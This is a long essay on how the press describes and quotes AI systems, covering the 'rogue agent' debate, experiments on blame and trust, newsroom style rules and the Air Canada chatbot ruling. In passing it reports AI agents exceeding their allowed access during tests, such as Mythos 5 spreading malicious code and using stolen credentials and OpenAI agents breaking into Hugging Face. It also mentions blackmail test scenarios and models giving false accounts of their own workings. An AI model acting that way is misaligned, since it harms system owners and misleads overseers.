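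Many news stories described these agents as rogue, so many that Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes on technology and ethics for the Columbia Journalism Review, lost count. Her October 2026 article there, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, appeared a month after the Associated Press warned against human-like descriptions of AI. She compares the agents to a child who gets onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password is a room number and a surname, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. She argues that journalists who borrow the companies' human-like language help hide the human decisions behind a system's flaws.

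The documented conduct supports her on one important point. "Rogue" usually describes an agent that abandons its orders for purposes of its own, but in the incidents Anthropic examined, the models pursued their assigned task with too little regard for anything else. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The word also obscures differences in what people did. A contractor's misconfiguration, a deliberate connection to the internet and a breach of an isolated environment call for different remedies.

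Her comparison understates the rest of what happened. The child used a password that worked as the hotel intended, while Mythos 5 spread malicious code to strangers' computers and then used stolen credentials, over many hours and despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The test's misconfiguration cannot explain that gap, because all the models faced the same test. Part of the cause is how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

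Alternatives to "rogue" can mislead too. Navaroli herself writes of "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which correctly holds the company responsible but could suggest that its staff ordered a break-in. OpenAI's own wording errs in the other direction. In one sentence of a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI describes "an AI agent that compromised their infrastructure" and expects such incidents to become "more commonplace", as if they were outside anyone's control. The sentence leaves out who was running the agent. "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI was running" is longer, but it makes clear both what the software did and whose software it was.

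The media commentator Chad Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that attributing human motives to machines can inflate the threat they seem to pose. In July 2026 the British peer Luciana Berger complained of too little coverage, telling an audience of politicians that she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find reports of the OpenAI attack. Both can be right, since a newspaper may sensationalize an event and still give it too little space.

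### What officials asked about

Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) uses the contested word "rogue" in its headline. The letter to Anthropic contains the word only in the web address of a Guardian article cited in a footnote. The House Democrats ask about "potential negligence on the part of Anthropic", the contractor's monitoring, and who learned of the break-ins and when. Some of their questions treat the models as actors, such as those about each model's objectives, but they demand that the company answer for the models.

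The letter is good evidence that disclosure and reporting reached Congress, because it cites Anthropic's account and articles in The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian. According to Reuters, the lawmakers also cited a Reuters report on monitoring failures at OpenAI. They used the press as a source of information about events rather than of statements by an AI system.

The European Commission's questions also followed the companies' disclosures. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The subject was what agents had done to other people's systems, rather than anything a chatbot had said.

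Sanders's case shows the shift from invented test scenarios to real events. In February he told the Senate that AI can blackmail. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause in development. Berkemeyer reports in *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’* that Sanders based the demand partly on recent incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. This evidence was much better than what he had in February, but he wanted to slow the industry down both times, so neither the test nor the incidents can explain why he held that view.

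### Stories that return as training data

Coverage of AI may also affect AI itself. Training data includes news stories about scheming machines and the fiction those stories recall. A model given the role of an AI facing replacement might then continue the plot the way those stories usually do. Chatbots' criticism of Kevin Roose after the Sydney affair may be an early example of this feedback loop.

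Experiments show that developers can change a model's behavior by training it on selected stories about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on several kinds of material and tested them on fictional dilemmas. Stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehavior, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on one test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

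These results make the loop plausible but do not show that news coverage drives it. The researchers chose the stories and deliberately trained models on them, whereas news articles are a small part of a large, mixed body of training data, and later training may undo their influence. Evidence that good stories help also does not establish that alarming ones do harm, or how much. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause.

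To test whether news coverage affects a model's behavior, researchers would need to train two versions identically, except for leaving articles about AI blackmail or break-ins out of one version's training data. They would then need to compare the two in situations unlike any already published, because the blackmail test is now famous. A model given a scenario with an executive named Kyle Johnson and a 5 p.m. deadline may continue the story from its training data, or it may recognize the test and behave well. Neither result would show how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

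## What experiments and surveys show about readers

Critics of headlines such as "Grok apologizes" predict that human-like wording will shift blame from the company to its chatbot. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes an episode at Stanford's medical center that seems to fit. In 2020 the center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders apologized and pointed to a complex algorithm. Some of the residents who protested chanted "Algorithm sucks". They clearly blamed the algorithm, but the chant doesn't show whether they blamed the hospital any less, so experiments on wording need to measure blame for both the company and the chatbot.

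### Matched articles about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of human-like wording in ordinary explanatory articles. US readers gave their opinions before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts. Some packets were about language models, others about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each came in a human-like version and a plain version with the same substance. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Of the 815 people left after the researchers excluded those who failed a reading test, 366 had read a human-like version, 352 a plain version and 97 a separate packet about AI's dangers.

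A standard significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that the data support there being none. The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | the wording has an effect) / P(data | it has no effect)

If an effect starts at even odds, a Bayes factor of 3 raises its probability to 75%, and a Bayes factor of 1/3 lowers it to 25%. Researchers commonly treat Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

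With both technologies pooled, the data favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including how readers ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system when something went wrong. The data were inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the data still favored no effect on how readers ranked the developer's responsibility, but were inconclusive about the AI system's.

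These results don't rule out a small effect. With groups of this size, a conventional test would detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about 80% of the time and would often miss smaller ones. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could matter when millions of people read such language for years.

The packet about dangers, which compared AI with nuclear weapons, did change opinions. Its readers came to view AI's impact on society less favorably (Bayes factor above 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The second result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The researchers also did not compare the changes in this group with those among readers of the other packets, who answered the same two sets of questions. Even this packet did not seem to change how much responsibility readers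 assigned to developers. An article's content can therefore change opinions about AI within an hour, but its choice of verbs made no detectable difference.

However, the experiment could detect an effect of the packet's human-like wording only if that effect carried over to unrelated incidents, which is a demanding test of the critics' claim. Everyone judged those incidents from the same descriptions, including one of a restaurant's chatbot that "gives incorrect information" about opening hours. Critics of the Grok headlines are mainly worried about how a headline's wording affects people's judgment of the event it describes.

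### One medical error in two versions

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, varied the wording of a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice puts several people in the hospital and kills one. In the agentive version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the opening sentence is about the company that created the chatbot. Students at the University of South Carolina read the story and rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients separately, from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 122 of the 157 recruits, because the others didn't finish or couldn't recall the main facts.

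| Average responsibility | Agentive version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The researchers conclude that agentive wording made students at every level of AI experience hold the company less responsible. Yet the company's average is slightly *higher* in the agentive version. They caution that averages describe these ratings poorly, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and they rely instead on a model of the odds of giving a higher rating. The model lets the effect of the wording vary with how much experience a student has with AI:

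difference between versions = b₁ + b₂ × log(experience)

For the company's responsibility, b₁ was negative and b₂ was positive. The coefficient b₁ gives the effect only for students at the zero point of the experience scale, not the average effect for all students. Because b₂ has the opposite sign, the difference shrinks as experience increases and can eventually reverse. If the wording raised some students' ratings and lowered others', the average ratings could stay almost the same.

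It isn't clear which students blamed the company less, because the researchers don't state which version the software treated as the baseline. The model for the AI's responsibility has the same pair of signs, and there the researchers report that inexperienced students blamed the AI more in the agentive version. If both models used the same baseline, inexperienced students also blamed the company more in that version, and only experienced students blamed it less. This would fit the averages, since most of the students reported little experience with AI. Rerunning the models on the public data could settle the question.

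The study only weakly supports the claim that agentive wording protects companies. With groups this small, a comparison of averages could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more. The researchers also chose the best-fitting of several models, which tends to make the reported p-values too low. Responsibility ratings differed much more by experience with AI than by wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 59.6, compared with 33.8 for the quarter with the most.

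### Ratings and shares

The way researchers ask about blame may affect whether people shift it away from the company. In one of Joo's experiments, participants read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for vaccines or hid important news from the public. Some also read that the AI was called Tay, like Microsoft's chatbot, and was a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a love of *Star Wars*. They blamed the AI more than the other participants did, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated each party separately, and those who read the description did not blame the company, the programmers or the government any less.

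In another experiment, 101 people divided responsibility for an AI that had shown violent videos to young children. When the AI was described as "Tony", a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, they gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. The shares had to total 100%, so a larger share for the AI left less for the others, even if nobody thought any better of the company. The only further finding is that the reduction came from the company's share rather than from that of the programmer or the team managing the AI.

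The evidence for that is weak. The p-value of .045 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about .09. Joo predicted that some human party would benefit but did not specify which one, so testing several made a chance result more likely. In both versions, the company still received more blame than the AI. Joo urges caution because the results depend on how the questions are asked.

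Jurors in American injury cases often have to divide a fixed total of fault into percentages, unlike people who are simply angry at a company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 mock jurors do this for cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Of these jurors, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one of the two cases they judged. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical shares in the manuscript case divided the fault differently the second time.

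| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror B afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Juror C afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. Juror B scaled up the other three shares in proportion, so the company's 40% became 40/85, or 47%. Juror C reduced the company's share and assigned more fault to the victim and the user.

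In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Most of this was rescaling like Juror B's, and the figure falls to 27% when the researchers allow for it. In two of the four cases, the company had no causal role in the harm, so jurors had good reason not to assign it the AI's share.

Blaming a machine could therefore cost an injured person money, even when the law doesn't recognize the machine as a defendant. But the researchers did not vary the wording of the cases, so the experiment doesn't show that human-like language makes jurors blame the AI. Jurors assigned only slightly more fault to the AI if they credited everyday AI systems with more ability to plan or feel. The correlations were about 0.1 and could be due to chance.

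### Blame can move toward the builder

Describing an AI as the actor may sometimes lead readers to hold the people who built it more responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about an artwork similar to a computer-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500. The AI was described either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. Participants who read that it was an artist held the human artist less responsible, but held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The pattern was the same whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law, and it also appeared when participants divided the proceeds or the fine.

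In a chatbot story, the user who types the request corresponds to the artist, and the company corresponds to the technologist. "Grok undressed a woman in a photo" might therefore direct attention to xAI, while "a man used Grok to undress a woman in a photo" directs it to the man. The comparison is loose, because a technologist in a story about art is not a corporation accused of causing harm. Still, the result contradicts the idea that when people hold a machine more responsible, they must hold its maker less responsible.

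Facts about who decided what have much larger effects than any of these changes in wording. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user averaged 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had asked it only to make money, the AI's average rose to 73.7 and the user's fell to 49.7. The ratings were almost the same when the AI pursued power and had chosen that goal itself, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for the user. Adding the developer to the story reduced how much participants thought the user caused the harm, but not how much they thought the AI did.

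These results suggest that leaving out the prompt may mislead readers more than choosing the wrong verb. A story that says a chatbot produced something, but not that a user asked for exactly that, gives readers the equivalent of the experiment's version without an instruction. That version drew 26 more points of blame for the AI than the version with one. The effect might be smaller in news reports, since readers already have opinions about real companies, but the difference is large enough to make the prompt an obvious thing to test.

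### Trust in the machine

Critics also worry that human-like wording makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, had 954 people choose between pairs of invented products, such as two shopping assistants or two self-driving vehicles. The researchers randomly gave one product in each pair a human-like description and the other a plain one. Participants chose the product with the human-like description 51.0% of the time when asked which they would trust for themselves, and 50.9% when asked which would give users better output. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

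The descriptions used four kinds of human-like language, of which verbs of communication are the closest to "the chatbot said". When choosing products for their own use, participants picked the ones described in human-like language 51.4% of the time. Product type seemed to matter more. Participants somewhat preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first round of the study they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the study made so many comparisons. Many participants also wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less harm.

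Machine-like language can raise trust too. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany a news-style article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Each version of the article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

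When the article stressed risk, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no description. The human-like one raised it by 0.28 points, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the article stressed progress, the machine-like description made no difference and the human-like one lowered trust by about 0.1 points. "Precise" and "objective" are claims about quality as well as machine-like words, so the result doesn't show that a neutral phrase such as "the model generated" would have the same effect. Still, editors can't assume that technical language will make readers more skeptical.

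Neither of these studies measured blame. A reader could distrust a chatbot but still believe its statement that the company was fixing a fault, or trust its medical advice but still hold the company fully responsible for the chatbot's mistakes.

### What people believe about AI's feelings and dangers

In a study reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues also asked their mock jurors to rate, on two sliders, how far the AI systems they used every day could feel pain and pleasure. 66% chose zero on both. The rest allowed for at least a little feeling, but a rating just above zero may reflect uncertainty rather than a belief that the system is conscious. The sample was small and came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

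Descriptions can change such ratings, at least for a character in a story. In early 2022, Joo asked participants whether an AI could feel emotions and had a personality. The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 1.2 for the AI that showed violent videos and 2.2 for "Tony", the fun-loving guitar player. Participants who had just read that Tony was fun-loving could hardly deny him a personality, so his higher score may partly repeat the description. It is also weak evidence of what the same people would believe about ChatGPT a week later.

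Hoes and Gilardi (2025) collected the largest set of answers on AI risk for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveying 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Respondents considered immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, more likely than a catastrophe that threatened humanity, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

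In an experiment within these surveys, some participants first read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of The New York Times. In the two surveys that included the question, the headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one survey, people who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the next survey. As with the packet that compared AI to nuclear weapons, the subject of the coverage had a measurable effect. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary whether the speaker was a person, a company or a chatbot.

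Without such an experiment, a survey can't show how much of a belief comes from the news. People who follow AI news probably also use chatbots more, and someone who has spent many hours with a program that writes "I feel" could come to believe it has feelings without reading so in the news. Repeating a survey before and after a period of heavy news coverage doesn't solve the problem. In January 2026, for example, the public learned about Grok's images, its supposed apology, the official investigations and xAI's new restrictions within two weeks. A change in opinion over those weeks could have come from any of them.

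A survey in the first days of January could still have measured how many people wrongly believed that xAI had apologized for the images. Comparing readers of different outlets might have suggested where the belief came from.

### An experiment on quoted chatbots

None of these experiments compares a quotation from a chatbot with a paraphrase of the same output, or with a statement by the company. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues come closer, finding that arguments about health, finance and politics persuaded readers less when labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But readers can judge an argument partly on its merits, whereas they can judge a statement like "we are fixing the fault" only by the speaker's knowledge and authority. A direct test could use a news story about an invented chatbot, Pell, that has posted harmful images, and Norvane, the invented company that runs it. Each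 reader would see one of six versions, differing in only one sentence.

| Version | The sentence that varies | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | None | Starting point |
| Quotation | "We have found the fault and are fixing it," Pell said. | Against no statement: whether the quotation matters at all |
| Paraphrase | Pell said that Norvane had found the fault and was fixing it. | Against the quotation: direct or indirect speech |
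| Output | Pell generated a reply stating that Norvane had found the fault and was fixing it. | Against the paraphrase: the speech verb |
| Quotation with prompt | As in the quotation, plus "after a user asked it to apologize". | Against the quotation: disclosure of the prompt |
| Company statement | "We have found the fault and are fixing it," a Norvane spokeswoman said. | Against the quotation: whether readers tell the two speakers apart |

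The main question would be whether Norvane has acknowledged a fault, with "yes", "no" and "the story doesn't say" as answers. Only readers of the company statement should answer "yes". If readers of the quotation gave that answer almost as often, they would be treating the chatbot as a spokesman, the mistake critics saw in coverage of Grok.

Readers would then rate how much blame the company, the chatbot and the user who requested the images each deserve, from 0 to 100. They would divide 100 points among the three only after giving these ratings, so that the forced choice could not affect them. Finally, readers would say whether a regulator should investigate. A reader who believes that a repair is under way may see less need for an investigation, even while blaming the company just as much.

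The number of readers needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and 0.2 would be a reasonable value. If blame ratings vary as much as they did among the South Carolina students, a d of 0.2 is between 4 and 5 points out of 100. Because the table contains five comparisons, each should meet a significance level of 1% instead of 5%, so z_α is 2.58. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, z_β is 1.28. The formula gives about 744 readers per group, or nearly 4,500 in total, and the researchers should recruit about 5,000 to allow for people who fail a reading check. The same groups could detect a rise from 45% to 55% in the share who believe that Norvane has acknowledged a fault.

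A sample of this size would give a margin of error of about 2 points, so if the quotation and output versions produced the same average blame, editors could conclude that the verb has little effect on blame after one reading. The researchers should use several incidents, such as a medical error and a data leak, so that the result doesn't depend on a single story. They should also ask the main question again a week later, when readers may remember that somebody apologized but not who.

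Experiments that show readers a single article can't measure the effect of years of such headlines. To study longer exposure, researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that rewrites the attribution in AI headlines for half of the participants, changing "Grok says" to "Grok generated." After several months, the researchers could ask both groups who had apologized in the stories they read, and for what.

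## Rules for quoting AI systems, from 2023 to the dispute of September 2026

News organizations have had to write their rules on AI without such an experiment. Most govern how journalists may use chatbots in their own work, and few cover how to report on a chatbot's output when that output is the news. The Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook guides usage in many American newsrooms, addressed both subjects in the same week of August 2023.

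### Two documents from the AP

The first, Amanda Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, required AP journalists to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material" and to apply the agency's sourcing standards to it. They could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. Barrett, then an AP vice president, told Poynter (2023) that a reporter might still have ChatGPT summarize an article, as long as somebody edited the summary like any other copy.

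A day later the AP added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Nicole Meir writes that journalists should avoid using gendered pronouns for AI systems or attributing human characteristics to them, and should remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. Journalists should also avoid quoting company representatives about the power of their technology without checking their claims.

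The staff standard is the more useful of the two for quoting chatbots. A reporter who treated Grok's January 2026 reply about "lapses in safeguards" as unvetted would have needed confirmation from xAI before reporting that the company had found a fault. A reporter who only avoided giving Grok human characteristics could still have written "Text on the Grok account indicated that xAI was fixing the lapses," which passes on a claim that nobody had checked.

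The AP's exception for AI output that is the subject of a story covers only pictures, which its journalists may publish if the caption labels them clearly. Wired's exception is broader. David Bauder's *AP creates AI guidelines* (2023) reports that Wired will publish AI-generated text when its origin is the point of the story. A caption works well for a picture because readers mainly need to know that it isn't a photograph. Labeling a quotation "generated by Grok" doesn't tell readers what the user typed or whether xAI stands behind the words.

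Since 2023 the AP has relaxed its rules on using AI. *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* (America's Newspapers) describes an early trial in which a model translated English stories into Spanish for staff translators to edit. By July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists could also use AI for early research, document summaries and help with headlines, as long as a journalist reviewed every output. The AP's advice on describing AI has also become more detailed. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Chris Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition has an entry on "AI agent", which advises writers to explain the technology's specific use whenever they use the term.

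### What other newsrooms require

Reuters's top editors told staff in May 2023 that "a Reuters story is a Reuters story" however it is produced, and that the people named on it are responsible for it, according to The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023). Their memo, which Talking Biz News published, includes the newsroom motto "Be skeptical and verify." By the end of 2025, Reuters expected its staff to use AI 20 times a month. Managers were still getting comments such as "Claude made up this source", according to WAN-IFRA's *Beyond prompting* (2025), and went back to explaining what generative AI is and isn't. Within weeks, Reuters published its first story on the Grok images. The motto would have applied to that story, but a reporter can't use it to decide whether a reply from the Grok account counts as a statement by xAI.

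The BBC's rules also cover its own use of AI. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* reports that staff must not use generative AI for factual research or news stories. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) requires anything they make with AI to meet the same editorial standards as other content. The BBC's transparency advice adds that staff must label "artificial output that could be mistaken for real output". Editors could easily extend that principle to quotations, because the problem with Grok's replies was that readers could mistake them for xAI's own words.

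The Guardian's code describes generative AI as "not reliable or consistent". Its journalists may use AI to generate text for direct insertion into published work only in exceptional and specific circumstances, according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*. An editor who wanted to repeat the spliced GPT-3 essay of 2020 would now have to show that the circumstances were exceptional. The rule doesn't cover the newspaper's "xAI says" wording of January 2026, because The Guardian hadn't asked Grok to write anything.

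The rule that best fits that wording applies whether or not AI is involved. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) regulates much of the British press under a code whose first clause requires care over accuracy. IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the clause covers "misleading attribution", that editors must correct significant inaccuracies promptly, and that responsibility always rests with the publisher. Attributing Grok's reply to xAI looks like a clear case of misleading attribution. "Grok apologizes" would be harder to challenge, since an editor could answer that the words came from Grok.

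In the United States, members of the Society of Professional Journalists approved a revised code of ethics in the autumn of 2026, with 93% in favor. The revisions address machine-generated content, according to Editor and Publisher's *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*. One new line, quoted by Pew Research Center, reads "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". That covers invented sources and false attributions, but editors still have to decide for themselves how to quote a chatbot. A few months earlier, The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* had found that reporters covering AI had no consistent standards and were making up their own.

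In Germany, the technology journalist Svea Eckert spent nine months on a fellowship studying why coverage of AI goes wrong. Her essay *Chatty antwortet, Claude denkt*, published in November 2026 by Publix, a Berlin center for journalism, is advice rather than a code. She suggests writing that Claude "outputs text" instead of "answers" or "thinks", and that ChatGPT "was trained" instead of "learned", so that readers think of the people who built these systems. "Was trained" doesn't quite do this, because it leaves out who did the training. "OpenAI trained ChatGPT" names the company in the same number of words.

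Eckert puts most of the blame on how newsrooms work. One journalist told her that AI coverage "has no phone number", meaning that nobody in particular is in charge of it. She recommends naming a person or small team whom every desk can call, and giving them time to learn during working hours. On 2 January 2026, that might have helped editors more than a style rule, because they needed somebody who knew that the Grok account answers users automatically.

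### The Stylebook's post and three replies

On 23 September 2026 the AP Stylebook posted on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It then told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Frank Landymore, 2026) reports that several people who work for AI companies objected.

Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs "clearly think and understand". He argued that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes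 systems that can solve the most famous open problems in mathematics on their own.

Rozenshtein has a point about the first sentence of the post. It makes four claims, and some could be true while others are false. Someone who defines understanding by performance, such as finding a new proof, can conclude that a model understands without believing that it feels anything. Dean Ball's argument is of this kind. It supports "think" and "understand" if performance is the test, but has no bearing on "feel" or "want". Futurism's full headline describes the Stylebook as "clarifying" that AIs have no feelings, which treats a disputed claim as settled, although Landymore acknowledges some debate among philosophers and scientists in the article.

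Shevlin's principle is better than his example. A film review that says Optimus Prime mourns is describing a character, and the script settles whether he does. In a news story, "Claude understands the law" could be shorthand for a good exam score or a claim about a mind, and readers may not know which. But if people can use such words without meaning them literally, the AP can also discourage the words without declaring them false. The second sentence of its post does this on its own, and so does the advice that the Columbia Journalism Review quotes from the same warning, to explain "what a system does, how well it performs, who built it" and whom it could affect.

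All three critics work for companies that sell these systems and may benefit when the public thinks of the systems as minds. That is a good reason to examine their arguments closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. None of the three argued that a chatbot can speak for the company that runs it, which was the mistake in the January headlines.

### Who answers for the words

xAI's responsibility doesn't depend on who wins that argument. If Grok understands every word it posts, it still has no authority to apologize for the company, and if it understands nothing, xAI still has to answer for what its product posts.

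A Canadian tribunal ruled on a dispute of this kind in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages without deciding what chatbots understand.

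The chat text was good evidence in the Air Canada case because the dispute was about what the product had told a customer. But a newspaper would have been wrong to report that "Air Canada says mourners can claim discounts after flying", because the airline's policy did not allow such claims, even though it had to pay.

The decision is a limited guide for the press. A small-claims tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's reply. A reader who wrongly believes that xAI is reviewing its safeguards has no comparable loss to claim, so preventing that mistake is mostly up to editors.

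### Seven norms and what they cost

Critics and journalists have proposed many ways to quote AI systems more carefully. The table assesses seven that would have prevented documented mistakes.

| Norm | Error it prevents | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the company and report whether it commented | Readers take an output for a company statement | A call or email, and perhaps a delay | Strong: several outlets made this mistake with Grok |
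| Give the prompt, model, date and number of tries | A requested or rare answer looks spontaneous or typical | A sentence or two, if the facts are available | Strong that prompts change answers, indirect on how readers react |
| Link the transcript | Nobody can check the context | Privacy, harmful material, staff time | One good case, the Times' conversation with Sydney |
| Say who selected and edited the text | The best of several answers passes for the only one | A clause | Several cases, including The Economist's interview |
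| Check self-reports against logs | An invented cause or repair becomes news | The company usually holds the logs and may refuse | Strong: experiments have caught models giving false accounts of their own workings |
| Keep "apologized" and "admitted" for people | Readers think somebody has accepted responsibility | Duller headlines | Weak: no experiment has tested these verbs |
| Report rates for claims about behavior | One output stands for a habit | Many runs and a written method | Strong: the statistics are simple |

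The first norm is easy to follow, but it can turn a story about a product into publicity for its maker. The Objective cites a study of three American newspapers that found a more positive tone in stories where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Reporters disagree about how far to trust these sources. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for The Atlantic, thinks that executives generally believe their own forecasts. The writer Ed Zitron thinks that companies have every incentive to mislead. The disagreement hardly matters for a claim such as "we have fixed the fault", because a sincere executive can also be wrong. The reporter should attribute the claim to the executive and then try the product.

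Reporters often can't give the prompt because they have only someone else's screenshot, but they can still write that it doesn't show what the user typed. If the prompt would teach people how to produce abusive images, reporters can describe it instead of quoting it. Readers most need to know whether the user asked for the answer that made the headline. In the experiment with the AI that hacked bank accounts, the user's request affected blame far more than any choice of verb has.

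Publishing transcripts poses the greatest privacy risk. The man whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged had a strong interest in keeping his conversations out of the newspaper, even if his mother was willing to share some of them. An editor could print the relevant exchange, mark the cuts, and let an outside expert read the rest in confidence. Roose's conversation with Sydney raised fewer privacy problems because he was publishing his own words.

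Asking a chatbot about its own conduct is tempting because the chatbot always replies. When X briefly suspended the Grok account in 2025, users who asked Grok why got inconsistent explanations. Musk then posted that the suspension was a "dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, which Kara Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. A reporter could quote Musk on the cause, ask X for its records, and leave out Grok's explanations. If there are no records to check, the story should say that the cause is unknown.

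The evidence for reserving "apologized" and "admitted" for people is the weakest in the table, since the experiments on human-like wording found little or no effect on blame. But the norm can still be defended on grounds of accuracy. These verbs imply that somebody accepted responsibility, and if nobody at xAI did, they are inaccurate whatever their effect on readers. "Said" implies less, since people also use it of signs and clocks. An editor can therefore allow "the chatbot's reply said" and forbid "the chatbot admitted" with very little loss.

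Newsrooms will rarely have time for a proper audit on the day of a story, but they can easily add the words "in one reply", which stop readers from taking a single output for a pattern. A claim that a chatbot *usually* or *often* does something should wait until someone has counted how often it does.

An editor on deadline who has room for only two of the seven should include the company's response and the prompt. Readers can't work out either of these on their own, but most can tell that "Grok" is a machine.

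### When plain wording hides conduct

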